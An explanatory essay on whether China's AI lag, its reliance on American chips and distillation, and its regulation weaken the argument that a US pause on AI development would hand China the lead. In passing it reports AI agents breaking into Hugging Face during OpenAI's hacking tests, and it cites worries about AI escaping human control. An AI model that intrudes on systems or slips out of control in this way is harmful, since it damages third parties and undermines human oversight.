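# China's AI lag and regulation, and what they mean for a US moratorium on AI development

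## What a US moratorium would be, and how China entered the argument

A moratorium on AI development, or a pause, is a halt to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power, for a set time or until some condition is met. Scientists, campaigners and a few legislators have urged the United States to adopt one since 2023. The standard reply is that Chinese developers, the Americans' closest competitors, would carry on and take the lead if American developers stopped. The strength of this reply depends partly on what the moratorium would stop. In American debate, "moratorium", "pause" and "slowdown" refer to at least five policies, one of which would not slow AI at all.

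### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its developer builds it in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text, computer code and images through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the parameters to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. After trillions of fragments, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant.

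Post-training makes the model useful. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate good answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times. An automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on long, written-out reasoning to build its first "reasoning model", o1, released in September 2024.

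Both stages use compute, meaning computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI risk, explained in a podcast episode of late 2026 that companies need chips first to build better models and then to run them for millions of users. The chips sit in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Governments can count chips and buildings far more easily than ideas, which is why many proposals to restrain AI target compute. Export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines to China, also target compute.

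The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chinese developers include large technology companies, chiefly Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most of the Chinese companies publish their best work as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers and sell access. A moratorium could not recall an open-weight model once people had copied it.

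### Five policies under one name

The simplest of the five is a halt to frontier training. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for one in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that companies could keep selling their existing systems. It also said the limit could be set as an amount of computation per training run, which most researchers consider a good proxy for a model's power. The 2025 statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* sets no time limit. It calls for a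 prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

A halt can bind one country or several. Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents keep attacking a unilateral American pause that almost nobody wants. He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China also signs. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, who says the goal is not for one country to stop alone and fall behind. Alexander seems right about the leading campaigners, but less clearly right about Congress, where the one prominent bill would bind the United States first.

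Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes as its typical case a restriction on companies' inputs or methods, such as limits on compute or on using AI to automate AI research. Limits on automated research would restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the building of their successors, so that progress speeds up. Inside a laboratory, pacing might mean running fewer experiments at once and doing more testing of how a model behaves in extreme situations, according to La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026).

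Under a release delay, by contrast, laboratories keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each finished model to the public, usually to test it. ChinaTalk does not consider this pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before and outsiders only see them later. Those outsiders include Chinese developers, who cannot learn from a model that only its developer can use.

A ban on new data centres would constrain AI development by limiting computing power. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Senate text would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centres.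 It defines these as sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts with very power-dense or liquid-cooled server racks. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions: federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses and share the gains, no increase in consumers' electricity bills, local consent, and union jobs. One of those laws would also have to expressly lift the ban.

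The bill does not limit training. Developers could keep using every data centre already in operation, so frontier AI would keep advancing, but more slowly as compute ran short. The sponsors intend this slowdown. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up". People arguing about the bill tend to overlook its export clause, which would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. China would face broader export controls than it does now unless it passed such laws.

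The last policy would pause regulation rather than AI development. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a "moratorium" that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the proposal's backers cut the term to five years and still lost in the Senate, 99 to 1. The White House kept trying, with an executive order in December 2025 and a legislative blueprint in March 2026. Competition with China is used to argue for this moratorium, as well as against one on AI development. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser at the time, complained that a patchwork of state rules would "jeopardize America’s lead in the AI race", in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). None of these attempts had become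 a statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 elections

The open letter of March 2023 gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Within weeks, "Because China" was a standard answer to it, as Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* noted with some irritation. The newsletter quotes a Microsoft executive who told a Vox reporter that they did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had chosen to.

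That remark concerns what China would choose to do, not how far behind it was. On the second question, the Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that in any case nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control. Nonzero added that Beijing's draft rules were stricter than anything under discussion in Washington, and that America was more likely to lose to China by throwing its own society into chaos than by moving slowly. Other critics of the reply argued that Chinese AI depended on American research and would slow along with it. No laboratory paused, and six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were in a "race to the bottom".

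The easy answer became harder to give in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company few people outside China had heard of, released R1. This reasoning model seemed to rival the best American ones, and DeepSeek claimed a training cost of only $6 million. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

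The two sides have drawn opposite lessons from R1's release four months after OpenAI's o1. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that the release of o1 made R1 possible. OpenAI had kept its methods quiet, but o1 showed that the approach worked, so competitors could focus their effort on it. On this account, DeepSeek's success is evidence that the gap is small, but also that a follower can move fast because someone is ahead of it.

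Washington followed the first lesson. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and began removing rules that might hold developers back. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI and pressed experts at a Senate hearing on who is liable "when AI goes rogue", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

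On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked frontier laboratories to slow down, though not to halt training. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him within days. This was the first time the heads of leading American companies had asked for a slower pace together. The response was the same as in 2023, with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, saying that week that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), written for the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, gives a hostile interpretation of his remarks.

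Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had given the same answer to the data-centre bill, writing "A moratorium is China First" on the day Sanders introduced it. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders to choke off American data centres. It offers little evidence that Sanders was involved, citing only a panel discussion to which he had invited two Chinese academics.

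The bill's prospects have improved since the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two weeks after the elections, a group of House Democrats urged passage of the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Newsweek reports that Hawley wants a data-centre moratorium too. Much of this support comes from anger about electricity prices and has little to do with frontier models. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. President Trump, who could veto the bill, wants more data centres.

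### The argument in premises

Stated with some care, the reply about China has three premises:

1. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese models is small.
2. China would not stop if the United States did.
3. Falling behind China would be worse than the risk that a pause reduces.

The argument that the United States should not pause because China is close behind applies only to a halt that America undertakes alone, since under a treaty that held, China would have stopped too. The gap must also be small relative to the length of the halt. Most of the figures cited are lags, which measure how long ago the American frontier was where the best Chinese model is now. The argument depends instead on the catch-up time, which is how long China would need to reach today's American frontier. That is a forecast, and it could be much longer than the lag if Chinese developers lost something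 they now get from American ones.

Johnson and most officials who speak of a race accept all three premises. Vice President JD Vance has expressed the third, worrying that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and what people want from it. Arbel and Tokson quote both men and disagree with them.

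Some people expect Chinese progress to slow if American progress does, a view that doesn't depend on goodwill in Beijing. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, and uses the word "drafting" for all the ways a follower gains from a leader's work: training on the outputs of American models (distillation), reading published research, reusing proven methods, and stealing secrets. If the leader slows, the follower has less to gain from drafting. Others, including Nonzero in 2023, argue from China's domestic regulation that China would not carry on as before during a US moratorium.

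Amodei and some others would have the US slow down only as far as its lead over China allows. They accept that China may well keep going and that it would be bad for China to get ahead, but they think the lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. Others would have the US stop only if China does too. They accept that China would not follow if the US stopped alone, but they think its refusal could change. In Astral Codex Ten's imagined debate, the supporter of a pause points out that the side losing a race has the stronger incentive to agree to stop it.

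Arbel and Tokson reject the claim that falling behind would be the worse outcome. They argue that AI competition has no end point, that any lead quickly disappears, and that racing to superintelligence before anyone can reliably control it threatens both countries, whichever is ahead. Measuring the gap cannot settle this disagreement, because two people could agree on every fact about Chinese models and still disagree about a pause if one puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in five and the other at one in ten thousand.

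## The case that an American pause would give China the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put this case bluntly on 8 September 2026, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* interpreted his remarks as a response to Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

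On the 13th, the day after Amodei asked the laboratories to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the industry should. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also said that winning would help address the technology's risks. The same day, Speaker Johnson urged resistance to "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). His reason was that "China will overlap us" (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

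Two weeks later Johnson called opposition to data centres a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation). The evidence for that is thin. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* reports that the social network X had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which had posted material relevant to the debate over AI and energy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 percent of respondents supported slowing AI development.

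"We're only six to nine months ahead of China," said David Sacks, who left his White House post in March 2026, in June. "So really, every month counts." Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that he was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In September he made the same argument against a pause. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*.

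If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a six-month halt would erase a six-month lead and cut a nine-month lead to three months. An agency that took three weeks to approve each model would shorten the lead much less. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Sacks put the lead at three to six months and said Chinese companies were "catching up very fast", according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Almost a year and a half later, he thought they were further behind. But American developers had not paused in the meantime, so his estimates are weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

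### Why a few months might decide everything

These remarks don't explain how so short a lead could matter so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had tried to explain it two years earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers who, working day and night, could do decades of military research in a few years. He uses the Gulf War to illustrate how much difference decades can make. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost only 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more.

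Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find that country's submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He also thinks automation could plausibly raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, enough for the leader's output to far exceed everyone else's within a decade.

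If AI takes over AI research, he thinks "mere months" could be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every year and one country is six months ahead. Its best system is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead makes its system eight times as capable. But if that country paused and fell six months behind just before the speed-up, its rival would have the system that was eight times as capable.

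He also doubts that the American lead would last without effort, even if the United States never paused. When he wrote, the best Chinese models matched only second-tier American ones. But he expected Beijing to mobilise once it understood the stakes, to build power stations and data centres faster than America could, and to steal what else it needed. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could take the key methods, or even the weights of a model able to do AI research.

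His greatest fear about a Chinese lead is that it might make one party's rule permanent. A dictator with millions of obedient robots for police and soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a similar warning from Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation.

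Aschenbrenner's views on safety complicate the case against pausing. He expects that developers may have to slow down for about six months in the middle of the speed-up, to make sure they can control what they have built. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably rush on for fear of the other side. He therefore wants the United States to keep its lead until the most dangerous moment and use it to slow down then. On that reasoning, an early pause would use up the lead too soon. He has little faith in a treaty between close rivals, because either could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

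### From a better model to lasting power

The Gulf War is weak evidence of what a lead of a few months in AI models would be worth militarily, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a higher benchmark score does not produce a drone, because someone still has to find the minerals, make the parts, generate the power, train the engineers and get the aircraft to the front. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would automate much of this work too, though he concedes that unknown frictions could slow it down. His conclusion therefore holds only if superintelligence arrives, speeds up weapons research enormously, and gets the results built in quantity, all before the other side catches up.

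It is even harder to show that the lead would be permanent. In the example above, the follower also reaches the two-month doubling time, six months after the leader, and remains six months behind. The gap becomes permanent only if progress keeps accelerating, or if the leader uses its months of superiority to stop the follower. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. If winning requires stopping the follower, they say, it means conquering China, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation, and officials who intend this should say so. Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong temptation to disable a rival's data centres before it is too late.

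Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those Arbel and Tokson mention in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, huge investment and craft knowledge that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Aschenbrenner agrees that the methods leak, and says the essentials "could be conveyed in a one-hour call". He concludes that the laboratories must tighten their security, while Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often just speeds up the competitor.

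A more modest version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence. Responding to the 2023 open letter, Prasad and Welch's *AI Race* distinguished races with a finish line from "indefinite" ones, in which nobody wins permanently but falling behind is always dangerous. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Either country could always build another battleship, yet Germany feared attack whenever its fleet was weaker. Prasad and Welch worry that if China caught up in AI but its leaders expected to fall behind again, they might move against Taiwan while they could. This is a fair answer to the objection that the race has no finish line, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a country can recover lost ground, the danger of a pause depends on how far behind the country falls and for how long, and a short pause might be worth the risk.

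### Disputes over what a lead is and what racing does

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody specifies what the lead is in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He would count as a lead only a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a Chinese ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair. Aschenbrenner's essay contains a reply. He argues that a country can lag in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that superintelligence would speed up work in every field at once.

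That reply does not cover the models of 2026. For those, hacking comes closest to passing Bauschard's test. In May, Sacks warned that Chinese models could have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. If he was right, being ahead gave American defenders a real but temporary benefit, because they had about six months to use their own models to find and repair weaknesses.

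Other critics think widespread use matters as much as the frontier. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) cites data showing that some Chinese models can do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Prasad and Welch recall that Allied industry eventually overwhelmed better German and Japanese equipment in the Second World War, and expect AI to strengthen whichever industrial base adopts it.

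But if cheap and widely used models matter so much, a halt to frontier training would set the US back less than Sacks implies, because companies could keep selling and spreading the models they already have. On this view, a ban on new data centres would do more damage, since running models for millions of users also takes chips.

Racing may also make people more likely to lose control of AI. Arbel and Tokson expect commanders under pressure to hand decisions to AI agents because the agents are faster. They add that each country's spending looks like a threat to the other, which then spends more. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, yet assumes in discussing China that AI would obey whichever government owned it. Bauschard also fears that a large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics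 warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were nearing human-level AI.

Aschenbrenner replies that a close race is the most dangerous kind, so the United States should widen its lead. Amodei, who shares Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead, says Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Sacks places the responsibility on the companies: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that every month counts, because a voluntary halt by the two leading laboratories would lose as many months as a compulsory one.

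Prasad and Welch give the most candid reply. They would continue AI development unless the safety concerns became "overwhelming", so the dispute is about the size of the risk, as it should be. Their fear about Taiwan, like Bauschard's, is that Chinese leaders would gamble because they expect their position to get worse, so it is not safe to assume that an American lead would deter them.

### Selling chips to the competitor

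80,000 Hours accuses some of the most vocal people in this debate of not acting on their own argument. As a White House adviser, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. He also played down chip smuggling at a conference where he called the race "very close", according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", but he wants to sell it more chips. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so selling them chips could shrink the American lead, as a pause could.

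Money is also at stake. The New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped AI policy. He says ethics officials approved this, but 80,000 Hours objects that the White House's own lawyers issued the waivers. Transformer traces the industry's use of the China argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Transformer also acknowledges that some of the people making the argument sincerely believe it.

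Huang answers that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips become tied to Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers lose customers they need in order to improve. Sacks, who said "I consider myself to be a China hawk" in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025), has described winning as market share for American technology. Selling chips helps with that goal, but his figure of six to nine months refers to the gap between models, which a Chinese laboratory can use American chips to shorten. Beijing seems to agree with Huang about dependence, since it told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200 in order to protect its own chip industry, which makes the benefit Huang promises harder to obtain.

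The charge of inconsistency does not apply to everyone who fears a Chinese lead. Aschenbrenner called the export controls "a huge deal" and wanted Washington to go further in protecting American technology, and Amodei wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking machines. Even if Sacks is inconsistent, he could still be right about a pause.

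## The case that Chinese progress would slow along with American progress

When David Sacks predicts that Chinese developers would "race ahead" during an American pause, he assumes that they could keep up their speed without American help. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding had already disputed this in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and Xiao and Ding had studied 26 Chinese language models together. A month earlier, Sam Altman had warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry enough for China to make faster progress. The essay gave three reasons to doubt his warning: Chinese language models lagged well behind, they depended on American research and technology, and their developers already faced stricter rules than Americans did.

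### The argument of 2023

Chinese researchers had told the three that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind, and the essay put the lag at "years, not months". It warned readers not to be impressed by a model's size. Forbes had hailed WuDao 2.0, a 2021 Chinese model, because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, it showed only prerecorded examples. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from the same month, Ding gave a slightly shorter lag, saying that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks.

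The essay argued that Chinese teams mostly reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, so if innovation slowed elsewhere, they would probably slow down too, "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream". They also depended on foreign hardware. Seventeen of the Chinese models the researchers examined ran on Nvidia chips, and only three on Chinese ones. Ding had also found nothing in China like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to make a language model more useful and less toxic. He said this was because laboratories inside Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets, so they invested in a kind of model only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

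Joking about China's AI rules, a Chinese chief executive told Xiao that the country's chatbots could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A draft regulation from April 2023 would have required developers to verify the accuracy of their training data, which is very hard to do with text scraped from the internet.

The essay concluded that Congress could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. It compared the fear of Chinese AI to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength shaped American policy. It called for enforceable law on AI's harms but left open who should audit the companies and who should be liable. It did not call for a halt to training models. It held that well-designed regulation need not obstruct innovation, so its advice did not depend on what China would do if America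 slowed. Others soon brought the research into the debate over proposals to slow AI. For example, *The AI 'Race'*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, presented Ding's work as an answer to people who respond to such proposals by asking "What about China?"

### What DeepSeek and its successors changed

The claim about the lag has held up worst. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. The essay's "years, not months" was probably too pessimistic about China even when it was published. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. By March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer, and the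 best Chinese one, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. With that gap, users would choose the American answer about 56 times in 100. User preference tends to understate a lag, because most questions do not need a frontier model, but no Chinese model came close on this measure in 2023.

Expert opinion shifted after DeepSeek released R1. Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, now considered a US lead of more than a year or two unrealistic.

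Chinese AI developers still depend on American ideas, but less than they once did. In 2023 Ding thought Chinese companies were shut out of open-source development, in which outsiders find faults and spread improvements. By 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had become the largest model family on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives, according to Luong's testimony to a congressional commission on China (*Two Loops*, 2026). Chinese laboratories have also invented methods that American ones adopted. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says they lead the world in efficiency research, and gives as an example DeepSeek's redesign of the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. But the same newsletter argues that most of this work still goes into products that imitate American ones. A source in China told the newsletter that DeepSeek would probably be working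 on self-driving cars today if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

The argument that China depends on American hardware has held up much better. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Toner stood by this part of her argument after DeepSeek released R1. According to Windows Central, she still did not think China was leading, but she thought DeepSeek could dominate if Washington lifted its chip controls.

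Regulation, the third part of the case, looks like a weak reason to expect slow progress at the frontier. Ding correctly guessed that Beijing would soften its draft rules. He also expected censorship to push companies away from public chatbots and towards business software, but ByteDance's chatbot now has about 380 million monthly users. The rules may have hindered DeepSeek, but they did not prevent it from developing R1.

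### The water-skier and the cyclist

The newer versions of the argument rest almost entirely on China's dependence on American models. An Economist article from October 2026, which the Hindustan Times republished, compared Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. American developers have no better model to learn from, so they now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods. Chinese developers can train on the results, a practice called distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates in the article that without distillation the Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double.

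ChinaTalk reached a similar figure in December after also counting the other ways China benefits from following the United States closely. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. The newsletter concludes that slowing down is "more compatible with sustaining the US lead" than many people think, and that the United States might therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with Beijing. It expects that limits on American inputs such as compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

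Some Chinese executives also worry that imitation will keep them from taking the lead. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, his reason was that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. AI Under Heaven compares this with Soviet engineers whose superiors ordered them to copy a smuggled American chip exactly, and who therefore always stayed behind the Americans.

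But a water-skier sinks when the boat stops, whereas a cyclist who loses the slipstream has to work harder but can keep going, and will pass a leader who has stopped. Racing cyclists often ride behind a rival so that they can overtake near the finish. A commenter on AI Under Heaven's article made the same objection using cars, and took Zhang to be announcing that ByteDance was pulling out to pass.

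ByteDance is the best available test of whether Chinese AI can advance without copying American models. According to AI Under Heaven, the company had prohibited distillation of closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, since 2023. If its staff obeyed, which outsiders cannot easily check, then the Chinese model that came within 39 points of the American leader in March 2026 was built without directly copying the leader's answers. It may still have gained from copied open-weight models, published research and proven methods. Zhang accepts that going without distillation is making ByteDance fall behind. But the company has kept building models, more slowly than rivals that copy, as one would expect if Chinese developers could make progress on their own but went faster by copying.

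### What follows if China depends on America

There is good evidence that China would lose something if America slowed down, but it does not follow that China would be unable to overtake America if America stopped.

Suppose China is seven months behind and the United States halts all frontier training. Chinese developers would catch up in seven months at their current speed, in 14 months if losing American help halved their speed, and in 28 months if it cut their speed to a quarter. They would eventually catch up unless their progress stopped entirely. They might not lose much help at first, because they could keep learning from existing American models until they had nearly caught up. After that, they would have to advance by themselves.

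The strong claim therefore also requires that Chinese developers cannot do original work at the frontier. Some evidence supports this. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. At a Beijing meeting in January 2026, Justin Lin, the technical head of Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent", and called even that very optimistic, according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned at the same meeting that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

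This evidence doesn't rule out China overtaking the United States if American development stopped. Distillation limits a model that learns only by imitation, but ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese laboratory can copy an American model's code and then improve on it with reinforcement learning. American developers reached the present frontier with nobody ahead of them to imitate. Lin was presumably estimating the chance of overtaking American companies that were still advancing. Executives at the meeting blamed a shortage of computing power, of which America has ten to a hundred times as much, but a shortage slows progress without making it impossible.

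Hardly anyone claims outright that Chinese progress would slow along with American progress. The newsletter post *America First* comes closest, suggesting that if the two are tied, American pacing alone might be "nearly as effective" as global action and much quicker to arrange. The post calls this speculation. Nobody has yet measured how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones, and the post asks for this to be done. The Economist concludes that China "might not overtake even a slowing towboat", which leaves open what would happen if American development stopped. AI Under Heaven says a slowdown "may be no bad thing" as long as Chinese laboratories feel pressed to copy and Beijing approves, but a long American halt could well change both conditions.

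80,000 Hours holds the weak claim, that China could not keep up without American help. Anthropic agrees but draws a different lesson. In its scenarios for 2028, it argues that the United States should tighten chip controls and obstruct distillation to build a commanding lead. Amodei explicitly rejects the strong claim. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

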